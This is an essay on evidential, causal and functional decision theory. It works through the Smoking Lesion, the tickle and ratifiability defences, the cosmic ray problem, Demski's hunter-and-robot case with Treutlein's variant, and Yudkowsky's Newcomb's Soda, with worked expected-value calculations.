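Eells thought that EDT, properly applied, would also take both boxes. An agent may not always have a craving or similar feeling to go by, but he argued that a sophisticated agent always has a *metatickle*, a proposition that describes her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational agent to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. So once she knows what she believes and wants, she learns nothing more about the cause from her act.

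Deliberation may not lead an agent to such a state. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains an objection from Brian Skyrms. Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem moves gradually towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value, and that her choice gives her less evidence about the box as she becomes surer what she will do. If she starts out undecided, she leans towards taking one box. As she approaches certainty, the difference that her choice makes to the probability of a full box shrinks. When it reaches a tenth of a percentage point, the two acts have equal evidential value and she stops, almost but not completely sure that she will take one box.

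Huttegger keeps the first of Skyrms's assumptions and changes the other. He supposes that deliberation brings the two conditional probabilities together whichever way the agent is leaning, and that once they are equal they stay equal. She then ends up taking both boxes from almost any starting point. This result depends mostly on the new assumption that the correlation will disappear as she deliberates, which an evidential theorist who takes one box denies. Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, a predictor problem in which each choice makes the other look better, and finds that the model does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT in that case.

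### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its canonical form, proposed a test that does not require the agent to feel anything. She supposes that she has finally decided on an option and asks whether, given that decision, carrying it out would be at least as good as doing anything else. If so, the option is *ratifiable*. Jeffrey's slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, states the condition formally. Write a* for the decision to do a. Then a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

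E[V | a, a*] ≥ E[V | b, a*]

This requires distinguishing deciding from acting, because the agent has to consider deciding on one thing and doing another. Suppose that the credences of 80% and 20% are conditional on her decisions, and that any failure to carry out a decision is an accident unrelated to the lesion. If she has decided to refrain, her chance of having the lesion is 20% whether or not she carries the decision out. Refraining is then worth $794,000 and smoking $795,000, so refraining is not ratifiable. If she has decided to smoke, the chance is 80% either way. Smoking is then worth $207,000 and refraining $206,000, so only smoking is ratifiable.

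The result depends on what causes the slips. If the lesion sometimes makes a person light a cigarette after she has decided not to, and nothing else does, then smoking after a decision to refrain is a sure sign of the lesion. Smoking is then worth only $11,000, so refraining becomes ratifiable. Jeffrey came to see that his test had this weakness. Sobel reports that Jeffrey endorsed the test in 1981 but had changed his mind by 1983, because of a variant of the prisoner's dilemma that Bas van Fraassen suggested to him. In that variant, whatever would stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other as well.

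### Causes that no one notices

Both strategies assume the agent has access to something that carries all the information her act would give her. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has remarked that if she can sense a tickle, she isn't in a real Smoking Lesion case, meaning one that could help us choose between EDT and CDT. The forum post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* likewise denies that the tickle defence applies to the standard medical version of Solomon's problem. Yudkowsky's chewing-gum version doesn't require people to feel a craving first.

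In Sobel's popcorn problem, the agent cannot notice what influences her. A woman at the cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The word "popcorn" flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, too fast for anyone to see consciously. She knows that she is suggestible, and is nearly sure that she will go to the lobby only if the signal influences her, so going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Under EDT, she should go, even though she is nearly sure that there is none.

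Sobel grants, for the sake of argument, that deliberation would eventually make the agent's act irrelevant to whether there is popcorn, but EDT still wrongly recommends going. She starts by favouring the trip and becomes confident that she will make it, so she is already confident that there is popcorn by the time the correlation disappears. In the Smoking Lesion, smoking is better whether or not the agent has the lesion, so removing the correlation is enough to make EDT recommend it. Here it is not enough, because the best act depends on whether there is popcorn. Ratifiability fails too, since going is ratifiable and staying is not. CDT and FDT both recommend staying, because the vendor's stock depends neither on her act nor on the output of her decision function.

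In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action Newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel adds that followers of the two theories would hope for different things when someone else acts. For example, a mother who cannot feel her son's urges would be sorry to learn that he smokes, even if she knew that smoking was harmless. Her sorrow is a reasonable response to the news, and she makes a mistake only if she tries to stop him. So even when the tickle defence succeeds, it gives EDT the right answer only for agents with the right self-knowledge.

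Neal describes a case in which the lesion produces no urge that a person could notice. At one time, everyone wrongly believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others refrained. Researchers later discovered that there really was a correlation. A randomized trial found that smoking had no effect on cancer, and interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and refrainers. The only explanation left is that the lesion affects which decision rule people use, consciously or not. Those who have it tend to use a rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT.

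Eells and Ahmed both considered such a lesion and dismissed it. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of it. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to those people, so the lesion could not work by changing their decision rule. Neal replies that we can just as easily imagine that everyone has heard of it. Eells held that the lesion could not affect which rule a rational agent uses. But this requires the agent to have got decision theory right. Neal points out that many careful people get it wrong for decades, as the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows.

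Neal's reply succeeds, although he does not discuss one way out. An agent who already knew which rule she used would learn nothing more from her choice, and that knowledge would serve as her tickle. People who have not settled on a rule, or who are mistaken about which one they follow, lack this knowledge. For them, EDT recommends refraining and CDT recommends smoking. On a strict reading, TDT and FDT also recommend smoking, because the lesion is upstream of the decision function. But that function's output is now itself the sign of the lesion, so the correlation is harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

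### Where the correlation comes from

In the forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski makes the more basic complaint that the standard case is ill posed. It assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. But if everyone follows EDT and believes the problem's description, nobody will smoke, with or without the lesion. An EDT agent in such a population has no reason to think that smoking is a sign of the lesion.

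Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They say that in their formal model the EDT agent's probability distribution "lies to her". It would be accurate only if she lived among people who decide by some other procedure, and knew neither this nor her own desires. They cite Eells's 1984 objection that the case is contrived because it requires agents to be uncertain what they want, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the case. But earlier in the same paper, they use EDT's poor performance in the Smoking Lesion as independent evidence that EDT is irrational, to distinguish it from FDT, which also takes one box. If the case is unfair to EDT, that evidence is weak.

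Demski's objection doesn't show that the story is incoherent, because the smokers could be people who had never heard of the lesion and whose habits reveal a real correlation. But someone who has heard of it, and has thought about what to do, has to ask whether she should expect to resemble them. People who give away large sums tend to be rich, but someone who has lost track of her bank balance can't reassure herself by writing a large cheque to charity, because she isn't writing it for the reason that made the donors' gifts a sign of wealth. Similarly, the 1,600 people in the table smoked or refrained according to their urges, so their records may be weak evidence about an agent who refrains because of an argument about lesions.

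The relevant comparison seems to be with people who faced the same choice, knew the same facts, and reasoned in a similar way. Suppose they all reached the same conclusion. Then the share of them with the lesion is the same as in the population, 50%, and she learns nothing about whether she has the lesion from choosing as they did. If she also thinks she would learn nothing from making the opposite choice, smoking is worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000 under EDT, exactly as under CDT. But she has no data to support that assumption, because nobody in her group made the opposite choice. EDT also doesn't specify how narrow the group should be. It requires her to use her credences, but she has to find reasonable ones herself.

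The worry about reference classes is therefore an objection to the credences the story gives the agent, and only indirectly a defence of EDT. If the lesion influences careful reasoners too, as in Neal's version, even the right comparison group will show a correlation. A philosopher could also stipulate that the agent has considered all this and still regards her smoking as a sign of the lesion. But a survey of ordinary smokers isn't enough to justify that credence.

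### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a case against EDT that doesn't depend on a hidden desire or a survey. An agent must choose between $1 and $100. There is a vanishingly small chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she will have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

The cosmic ray problem grew out of a point Wolfgang Spohn made in 1977. An EDT agent who is certain she will take $1 never considers the $100, so she takes the $1. Evidential theorists usually reply that nobody should be that certain, since a cosmic ray might always interfere. In the cosmic ray problem, the agent has this uncertainty, but a ray strike would also leave her with a $1,000 hospital bill. If she expects to take $1, then taking $100 would show that a ray had struck. Taking the $100 would therefore be worth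 $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so she takes $1.

Her expectation only has to be strong enough. Let e be the chance of a ray, and r her probability that she will choose $100 if no ray interferes. If the two are independent, then

P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − r)e / [(1 − r)e + r(1 − e)]

This probability is 1 when r is zero and e when r is a half. If e is one in a million, EDT recommends taking the $100 as long as r is greater than about nine in a million. Below that, taking the $100 is such strong evidence of a ray that the expected hospital bill outweighs the extra $99.

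| Rule | What she expects to take | Value of $1 | Value of $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $1 | $1 | −$900 | $1 |
| EDT | $100 | −$999 | $100 | $100 |
| CDT | either | $1 | $100 | $100 |
| FDT | either | $1 | $100 | $100 |

The values for EDT assume that the agent is almost certain what she will do, and those for CDT and FDT are rounded to the nearest dollar. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. An EDT agent who expects to take $1 does so unless a ray strikes, so she is right that taking $100 would mean a trip to hospital. A CDT or FDT agent given the same warning would ignore it, take the $100, and prove the warning false.

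CDT and FDT both reach this answer, and both leave the chance of a ray at one in a million. An FDT agent also allows that the ray might reverse her function's output before she acts, so the values the two theories assign differ by about a hundredth of a cent.

EDT does not rule out the agent's initial near-certainty that she will take the $1. An evidential theorist could object that a sane person who sees $1 and $100 in front of her would not start with that expectation, and that nine chances in a million is a very low bar. That is true, and it makes the problem unlikely to arise. But an agent who somehow acquired the expectation would have accurate beliefs, follow EDT correctly, and turn down $100 every time. Discussing another problem, Yudkowsky and Soares endorse James Joyce's complaint that EDT deserves little credit for good results if someone else must first identify the best act and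 persuade the agent that she will choose it. The same complaint applies here.

She might instead appeal to self-knowledge, as in the tickle defence. Whether this helps depends on when the ray strikes. If it interferes after she has decided, her decision can play the role of the tickle. Given that she has decided on $100, taking $100 shows that no ray has struck, so the option is ratifiable. But $1 is ratifiable too, because given a decision to take $1, ending up with $100 would mean that a ray had struck. Jeffrey's test therefore permits both. To rule out the $1, she would have to compare the two decisions rather than the two acts, and note that deciding on $100 is worth about $99 more. This gives the right answer, but it brings EDT closer to FDT, which also evaluates something that comes before the act.

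This repair fails if the ray strikes earlier and changes the decision itself. An agent who expects to decide on $1 will treat a decision to take $100 as a symptom of the ray. Knowing her own beliefs and desires does not help, because her beliefs include the expectation that causes the trouble. This fits Huttegger's conclusion that EDT and CDT still conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective. Learning about her urge removed the evidential theorist's reason to refrain in the Smoking Lesion, but here EDT gives her more reason to do what she expects to do the better she knows what that is.

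She could also accept the verdict. Every agent like her who took the $100 lost $900, so the evidence supports her. But those agents took the $100 only because a ray hit them, and the ray also caused the loss. If agents like her had reasoned differently, nearly all of them would have been $99 richer. It is hard to see what she gains by treating that record as a reason to refuse the $100.

FDT's agreement with CDT therefore matters more here than it does when a smoker can feel her urge. Under both theories, an agent's forecast of her own choice is not a reason to make it, and in this problem that is clearly right. A logical theorist can endorse the result on her own grounds, since the ray does not depend on the output of her decision function. But unlike Neal's lesion, the ray reverses a choice at random and has no influence on which decision function the agent runs, so ignoring the correlation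 is much easier to justify than in Neal's case.

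## Robots that cannot observe their own preferences

Demski objected that the Smoking Lesion's correlation could not survive among people who all follow EDT and believe the story. In his 2017 post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he also tried to repair the problem by finding agents whose own choices produce the correlation, who know exactly how strong it is, and who still go wrong if they follow EDT.

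Demski had also come to suspect that nobody needs causal reasoning to choose well. An EDT agent who picks her policy before observing anything does well in many of the cases that causal theorists use against EDT. One is XOR Blackmail, in which a blackmailer writes to people after predicting how they will respond. So the repaired problem had to be one in which this kind of EDT agent does badly too. The post is part of a series, *CDT=EDT?*, in which he describes finding reasons to reject every argument that had once made him favour CDT.

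### The hunter's list

A manufacturer has built two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because tobacco costs money. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on the list, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but no robot knows its own type.

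Demski explains this ignorance by dividing each robot into two modules. The epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs but no information about its utility function. The decision module combines those beliefs with the utility function to evaluate each act. Because the epistemic module cannot observe the decision module, the robot acts on its preferences without knowing what they are and can only infer them from what it does. This rules out the tickle defence, which requires the agent to notice her urge. Demski admits that the two-module design is a bad way to build an agent, but he thinks it is a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

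| | Smoke-lover: destroyed / spared | Other robot: destroyed / spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | −90 / +10 | −101 / −1 |
| Refrains | −100 / 0 | −100 / 0 |

A smoke-lover that follows CDT holds fixed its 50% credence that it is on the list. Smoking is then worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and refraining is worth 0.5 × (−100) = −50, so it smokes. For the other type, smoking is worth −51 and refraining is worth −50, so it refrains. Both choices are correct. The hunter will destroy the smoke-lover whether or not it smokes, and smoking leaves it with −90 instead of −100.

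### Where EDT robots settle

Demski has the EDT robots explore so that they can condition on both acts. Each robot occasionally picks an act at random, so it smokes at some very low rate even if it has no reason to.

Suppose first that robots smoke only when they explore. Smoking is then no evidence of anything, an EDT smoke-lover calculates −40 and −50 just as a CDT one does, and it decides to smoke. Now suppose that smoke-lovers nearly always smoke and the others nearly never do. Smoking is then almost conclusive evidence that the hunter is coming, and refraining is almost conclusive evidence that he isn't. Smoking is worth about −90 and refraining about 0, so smoke-lovers stop. Neither pattern can last. The smoke-lovers settle in between, where smoking is just bad enough news to cancel the pleasure of it. Since destruction costs 100 and smoking is worth 10, that happens when

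P(destroyed | smokes) − P(destroyed | refrains) = 0.1

One of Demski's readers worked out what this implies. Let n be the share of smoke-lovers among all robots, and suppose that they smoke at k times the exploration rate, while the others smoke only when exploring. If exploration is very rare, then

P(destroyed | smokes) = kn / (kn + 1 − n)

P(destroyed | refrains) ≈ n

Setting the difference to 0.1 and solving for k gives

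k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

With equal numbers of each type, n is one half and k is 1.5. If the exploration rate is one in a thousand, 150 of 100,000 smoke-lovers and 100 of 100,000 other robots smoke. A robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being on the list, compared with almost exactly 50% for one that refrains. Smoking is worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50 to a smoke-lover, the same as refraining. A little noise in the robots' calculations is enough to produce this mixture of choices.

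The formula holds only while smoke-lovers make up less than 90% of the population. Above that, if smoke-lovers smoked at close to the exploration rate, a robot that refrained would already be more than 90% sure that it would be destroyed, so smoking could not be bad enough news to deter it. Smoke-lovers therefore smoke much more often, at a rate of 10 − 9/n, which is about 53% when n is 0.95. The reader confirmed both results with a simulation.

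In the equal population, nearly every EDT smoke-lover refrains from smoking, and the hunter destroys it anyway. Each of these robots ends up 10 worse off than a CDT smoke-lover, so they can't answer a causal theorist's criticism by pointing to their wealth, as one-boxers can. An evidential theorist also can't object that the story gives them false credences, as she could in the original lesion case, because their estimates of 60% and 50% are true of robots exactly like them.

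### Choosing a policy in advance

Demski uses "updateless" for any theory that an agent applies once, when she comes into existence, to choose a policy for the rest of her life. Updateless EDT picks the policy that is the best news, and updateless CDT the one with the best effects. Both can avoid mistakes that come from reacting to an observation. In XOR Blackmail, for example, receiving the letter makes paying look attractive to an EDT agent, but she would have committed herself not to pay if she had considered it beforehand.

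The robots have no observation that they could usefully disregard, because a robot that has just left the factory knows as little about its type as it will when it decides whether to smoke. Smoking and refraining therefore each have the same value as a policy that they had as an act. The robot's preferences already influence which policy it picks, so picking the policy of smoking is evidence that it is a smoke-lover, and updateless EDT gives the same poor results as ordinary EDT. Updateless CDT recommends smoking, which it values at −40, as before, compared with −50 for refraining.

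A designer who cared equally about both types would do better by telling every robot to smoke if it loves smoking. This would average 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45, compared with −50 if they all refrained. But no robot is in the designer's position, because each robot already has one set of preferences when it first chooses and doesn't know which.

A commenter suggested getting around this by making a robot's policy a program that can consult the robot's real utility function, even though its epistemic module cannot. Both types might then choose to replace themselves with CDT agents. Demski replied that the robots that dislike smoking would refuse. Such a robot gives itself a 0.5 probability of being a smoke-lover, in which case its replacement would smoke, and it judges that outcome by its own dislike of smoking. It therefore values the replacement at 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5, slightly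 less than the −50 it expects from refraining. It would prefer to hard-code a dislike of smoking into its successor, but choosing to do so would be evidence about its type. The commenter agreed that the proposal failed.

So the robot case is a reason to prefer updateless CDT to updateless EDT. Demski was cautious about how far this reason extends, since one could instead build agents that know what they want. The case is somewhat relevant to logical decision theories, because Dai's first version of UDT uses conditioning where FDT uses intervention. But Dai's agent can read its own source code and could presumably find its utility function there, so it could not be one of these robots.

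### Payoffs that favour EDT

In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein showed that the same design can be used against CDT. He kept the hunter but changed the payoffs. His smoke-lovers don't mind being destroyed. They gain 10 from smoking, but then become terribly sick and lose 100 if they are still alive. So a smoke-lover wants to smoke only if the hunter is about to destroy it. The other robots lose 100 by smoking whether or not the hunter destroys them, and refraining is worth 0 to every robot.

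A CDT smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list. Smoking is worth 10 if it will be destroyed and −90 if it won't, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and it refrains. The hunter then destroys it, and it has missed a harmless pleasure. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that robots of the other type never have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and is sure to be destroyed. Smoking is therefore worth about 10, so it smokes and gets the 10.

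Treutlein's calculation leaves out exploration, and EDT's success is less secure when it is included. If some of the other robots occasionally smoke at random, EDT recommends smoking only when a robot that smokes is more than 90% likely to be a smoke-lover. With equal numbers of each type, this requires smoke-lovers to be smoking already at more than nine times the exploration rate. If they have only ever smoked when exploring, smoking also has an expected value of −40 under EDT, and they go on refraining. EDT smoke-lovers therefore keep smoking only if they already smoke often enough. CDT smoke-lovers refrain either way, so EDT gives a better result only for robots that already have the habit of smoking.

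Another commenter defended CDT with a story about a kingdom of good and evil people who may not know which they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, worth 10 to her, and afflicts an evil person with itching for the rest of her life. From a good person's point of view, taking the sword is worth 10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil, and leaving it is worth 0. These are the payoffs of Treutlein's smoke-lover. A good person who thinks she is as likely to be evil as good should surely leave the sword alone, as CDT recommends. (The commenter says CDT would recommend taking it if most people were good. With these payoffs, more than 90% of them would have to be.)

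The commenter accepted that a real person might do better. She could imagine wielding the sword, notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroic deeds, and conclude that she is good. But in the problem as stated, she doesn't have that evidence. The commenter thought it clear that she should leave the sword in a society where people could learn about their own decision-making only by watching what they did.

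This reply shows that refraining is sensible given the evidence available before the choice. It is less convincing as a defence of ignoring the evidence that the choice itself would provide. In a population where only good people decide to take the sword, nobody who decides to take it is disappointed. Even a CDT agent who knows this cannot use it, because she holds fixed her credence that she is good while she compares her options.

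Demski tried to combine the advantages of both theories by comparing each act with its alternative on the evidence that the act provides. The *gain* from an act a, when b is the only other option, is

Gain(a) = E[V | a] − E[V | a, do(b)]

Demski's rule seemed to make the smoke-lovers smoke in his own case, and at first he thought it would do so in Treutlein's case too. Treutlein found a mistake in the calculation. If smoking is a sure sign of being a smoke-lover, the gain from smoking is 10. The gain from refraining is 90 − 100s, where s is the probability of being a smoke-lover given that one refrains, and this is more than 10 whenever s is below 0.8. Here s is at most one half, so the rule recommends refraining, and Demski withdrew it.

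### Two utility functions in one calculation

Treutlein also explained what goes wrong in both cases. When an EDT smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is *not* a smoke-lover, it multiplies the probability of that possibility by the value a smoke-lover would place on the outcome, instead of the value it would place on it in that situation. In Demski's case, it counts +10 for smoking and being spared. But the hunter spares only robots that dislike smoking, and for them the same outcome is worth −1, so no robot ever receives the +10.

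To correct this, the robot would have to evaluate each possibility with the preferences it would have there:

E[V | a] = P(lover | a)·E[V_lover | lover, a] + P(other | a)·E[V_other | other, a]

Every robot would then do the same calculation, whatever its type. Its choice would give it no information about its preferences, and EDT would agree with CDT.

However, the correction has the odd result that a robot's own preferences would no longer affect what it does. In Demski's case, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that dislike it. In Treutlein's case, smoking would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and refraining 0, so no robot would smoke, including those that would benefit. The calculation also requires a common scale for the two utility functions, which the original problem did not need.

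It still seems right to blame a design that lets preferences guide an agent's choices but not her beliefs, and this diagnosis applies to CDT as well as EDT. The −90 that deters Treutlein's CDT smoke-lover is the value of smoking and then surviving as a smoke-lover, which never happens. Each theory does well with one set of payoffs and badly with the other, so neither case is strong evidence about which theory to prefer.

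### Is this kind of ignorance avoidable?

Another commenter tried to produce the conflict without such a peculiar design. An agent must decide whether to attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. She thinks the odds are even, but she can do a long computation that will lower her payoff by 10 and change her estimate to either 1% or 99%. CDT recommends doing the computation, which has an expected value of 34.5, compared with −450 for attempting the mission without it. The commenter argued that an EDT agent would be tempted to skip the computation and attempt the mission, because agents who attempt it have usually computed a 99% chance of success, so she would treat attempting it as a sign that she would succeed.

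Demski answered that an EDT agent conditions on everything she knows, including that she has not done the computation. The commenter conceded that the example rested on a confusion, and concluded that the two theories recommend different actions only if the agent is badly designed. A more recent forum post, *Is EDT correct?*, reports similar trouble finding a case where logical versions of the two theories differ. It looks for a logical fact that is upstream of both the agent's decision and something apparently unrelated to it, but finds no convincing example.

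In a sequel published in October 2017, Demski wrote that Treutlein's comment had almost made him give up on CDT. He now thought that both theories made a mistake, EDT by treating evidence as influence and CDT by discarding the evidence. His example is a football fan who can never remember which team he supports but nearly always buys the right team's merchandise on impulse. If he buys a mug, it will probably be one he likes, so an EDT agent in his position buys one. A CDT agent considers each mug separately, thinks it is more likely to be the wrong one than the right one, and buys nothing.

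Demski proposed a rule that he recognised, in a second sequel, as Jeffrey's test of ratifiability. An act passes the test if it still looks best to an agent who has decided on it. Under this rule, the smoke-lovers in Demski's own case smoke, because smoking is better for them whatever they learn about themselves. In Treutlein's case, both acts pass, so the rule allows the better choice but doesn't require it. A smoke-lover that learns it will smoke knows that it is on the list and prefers to smoke, but one that learns it will refrain remains unsure whether it is on the list and thinks smoking too dangerous.

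In the second sequel, he also considered choosing between ratifiable acts by their expected value, and found a case where that goes wrong. Suppose Treutlein's smoke-lovers hate being smoke-lovers, which lowers their utility by 1,000. Refraining from smoking then has the higher expected value because it leaves them unsure whether they are smoke-lovers, even though it doesn't change whether they are.

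*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, a later post in the series, gives conditions under which self-knowledge removes the conflict between EDT and CDT. The agent chooses a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each act. She must know which strategy she has chosen, and nothing else may directly influence her act. Her knowledge of the strategy then screens off the act from its hidden causes, so conditioning and intervening give the same values, and EDT and CDT permit the same strategies. The theorem does not apply to Demski's robots because they lack this knowledge.

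The agreement has a drawback for logical decision theorists, because it extends to Newcomb's problem. Demski compares knowing one's strategy to knowing the output of one's abstract algorithm, and that output connects the agent to Newcomb's predictor. An agent who already knows the output learns little about the prediction from her act, so if the predictor is imperfect, EDT joins CDT in taking both boxes, while FDT still takes one. Demski later became less confident in the general argument because his framework could not represent XOR Blackmail.

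### What an FDT robot would do

Demski does not work out what FDT recommends to his robots, so the derivation below applies the method that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the Smoking Lesion, with one decision function for each set of preferences. Other robots run the same functions, but nothing they do affects the hunter's list.

Take a robot that is in fact a smoke-lover. Let p be its credence that it is one, and q its credence that the other type's function outputs "smoke". It supposes that the smoke-lovers' function has a given output. That output controls what it does only if it is a smoke-lover, so with Demski's payoffs the two suppositions are worth

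smoke: p·(−90) + (1 − p)·q·10

refrain: p·(−100) + (1 − p)·q·10

The difference is 10p, so it smokes. With Treutlein's payoffs they are worth

smoke: p·10 + (1 − p)·q·(−90)

refrain: (1 − p)·q·(−90)

The difference is again 10p, so FDT's smoke-lover smokes here too, while CDT's does not. The CDT robot abstains because it might smoke and turn out to be the other type. The FDT robot doesn't count this against smoking, because a robot of the other type would be running the other function, and changing the output of the smoke-lovers' function would not make that robot smoke.

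FDT seems to disagree with CDT in this one-agent problem and to do better. But this result requires the robot to consider the smoke-lovers' function specifically. If it can only suppose that "my function, whichever it is, outputs smoke", and it holds its credence about its type fixed, it gets the same values as CDT. The table gives the values for a smoke-lover when p is one half and q is zero.

| What the robot can identify | Demski's payoffs, smoke / refrain | Treutlein's payoffs, smoke / refrain |
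|---|---|---|
| Which function it runs | −90 / −100 | 10 / 0 |
| The smoke-lovers' function, but not whether it runs it | −45 / −50 | 5 / 0 |
| Only "my function" | −40 / −50 | −40 / 0 |

With Demski's payoffs, FDT recommends smoking however much the robot can identify. With Treutlein's, the recommendation depends on it.

In the middle row, the robot evaluates outputs of the smoke-lovers' function because it is a smoke-lover, yet it thinks there is an even chance that it isn't one. This is strange, but it doesn't strictly break Demski's rules. The epistemic module could work out what follows from each output of each function, and the decision module could then select the results for the function that has its own preferences, without giving the epistemic module any new information. But if the decision module may use its preferences to select a hypothetical, it could equally well use them to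 select the probabilities that apply to smoke-lovers. CDT and EDT robots with the same freedom would also smoke in both cases. FDT's advantage therefore comes mostly from self-knowledge that the problem was meant to exclude.

A logical decision theorist could reply that she has a principled reason to allow it. On her theory, an agent chooses the output of a particular function, and a function that takes different preferences as input can have a different output, so an agent who can't specify her preferences hasn't fully specified what she is choosing. This is a fair account of what FDT requires, but it suggests that FDT doesn't yet apply to these robots, not that it gives them better advice. A commenter on *Counterfactuals* argued similarly about the lesion itself, saying that a procedure with "a disposition to smoke" is not FDT but some other theory that can handle uncertainty about its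 own dispositions. This argument isn't enough to dismiss Demski's case, because both types of robot can follow the same rule and differ only in their preferences. But the commenter also thought such a theory worth looking for, since people are often unsure of their own minds, and FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it assumes an agent who can say which function she is running, or at least which functions she might be running.

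## Newcomb's Soda and the two-boxing gene

Demski's two types of robot differ in their preferences as well as their fates, so they are hard to compare with an agent facing Newcomb's predictor. Newcomb's Soda and the two-boxing gene keep the payoffs of Newcomb's problem but replace the predictor with a physical marker that correlates with the agent's choice. The marker is a drink in the first case and a piece of DNA in the second. If a logical theory recommends something different in these cases than in Newcomb's problem, the reason must be how the marker is connected to the choice.

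### The soda trial

Yudkowsky introduced Newcomb's Soda in his 2010 paper as a converse of Newcomb's problem. In a double-blind clinical trial, a pseudo-random algorithm assigns half of the subjects Chocolate Soda and the other half Vanilla Soda. Each soda produces a strong desire for ice cream of the same flavour. The desire is entirely subconscious, so a subject can discover it only by seeing which ice cream she picks. After drinking her soda, she enters a room and chooses either chocolate or vanilla ice cream to eat. When the trial is over, everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who ate vanilla ice cream receives $1,000, whichever soda they drank.

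The agent knows all this, and also that 90% of the earlier subjects who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk Chocolate Soda and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda. Under EDT, chocolate ice cream is therefore worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. A CDT agent holds fixed her 50% credence that she drank Chocolate Soda. For her, chocolate is worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so she eats vanilla. The tickle defence cannot make the two theories agree here, because the agent has no tickle to notice.

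Yudkowsky put this problem and Newcomb's problem, with 90% accuracy in each, to four friends who had not heard of either. One took both boxes and ate vanilla. The other three took one box and ate vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. Four people are a very small sample, as Yudkowsky admits, but the combination of one box and vanilla conflicts with a well-known explanation of why people take one box, which Nozick suggested in 1993: people use a weighted mixture of evidential and causal expected utility. In both problems, evidential utility favours one option (one box, or chocolate) by $799,000, and causal utility favours the other by $1,000. Someone who gives evidential utility more than 1/800 of the weight should therefore take one box and eat chocolate, while someone who gives it less should take both boxes and eat vanilla, so no weighting produces the three friends' answers.

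### Why TDT recommends vanilla

TDT does produce those answers. The algorithm assigns the sodas at random, and the experimenters pay the million according to the assignment. Neither depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so a TDT agent leaves her chance of having drunk Chocolate Soda at 50% whichever output she considers. Her output controls only the $1,000.

This is straightforward if the soda only gives her a desire, but less obviously right if it affects how she reasons. Yudkowsky's analysis of the chewing-gum problem, which he says has the same structure, covers that possibility. Like Demski on the Smoking Lesion, he asks how the correlation could survive once people had read the research. He answers by imagining that the gene determines which decision procedure a person uses. People without the gene follow EDT, with no tickle defence, and avoid gum, while people with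 it run a different procedure, X, and chew gum.

In his diagram of this case, the gene determines which of the two computations a person runs. It doesn't affect what either computation outputs, because that is a fixed mathematical fact, and the outputs don't affect who has the gene. If X had output "avoid gum", everyone with the gene would have avoided gum, so avoiding it would no longer have been a sign of lacking the gene. These people would still have had the gene, and more of them would have developed abscesses without the gum's protection.

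The same reasoning applies to a soda that changes how people decide. If Vanilla Soda makes its drinkers run a procedure that picks vanilla, they would still have drunk Vanilla Soda had that procedure picked chocolate, and they would have lost $1,000. This gives a logical theorist a better answer to Neal's lesion, which influences people's choice of decision rule, than pointing out that the lesion is upstream. She can admit that her procedure's output is a sign of the lesion, because a different output would have changed which choice indicates the lesion without making anyone healthier.

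### What the earlier subjects knew

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* defends choosing chocolate and proposes that theories like TDT and UDT should incorporate the evidential reasoning that supports it. It argues that the answer depends on what the earlier subjects knew. If they didn't know the sodas and ice creams were connected, they are the wrong comparison group for the agent, like the ordinary smokers in the Smoking Lesion. Eating chocolate to get good news would then be as foolish as giving the hospital a false address to avoid receiving a bad biopsy result. But if the earlier subjects had the same information as the agent, some of them presumably reasoned as she does, and the 90% figure applies to her. The post prefers this interpretation because the agent is also a subject in the trial and has no reason to think she knows more than the others did.

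The post is right that this matters under EDT, but the payoffs are so unequal that it matters less than one might expect. Let x be the agent's probability that the 90% figure holds for people who reason as she does, and suppose that otherwise her choice is no evidence about the soda. She should eat chocolate if

(0.5 + 0.4x) × $1,000,000 > (0.5 − 0.4x) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which requires only that x is greater than 1/800. So an EDT agent eats chocolate even if she is 99% sure that the earlier subjects were unlike her.

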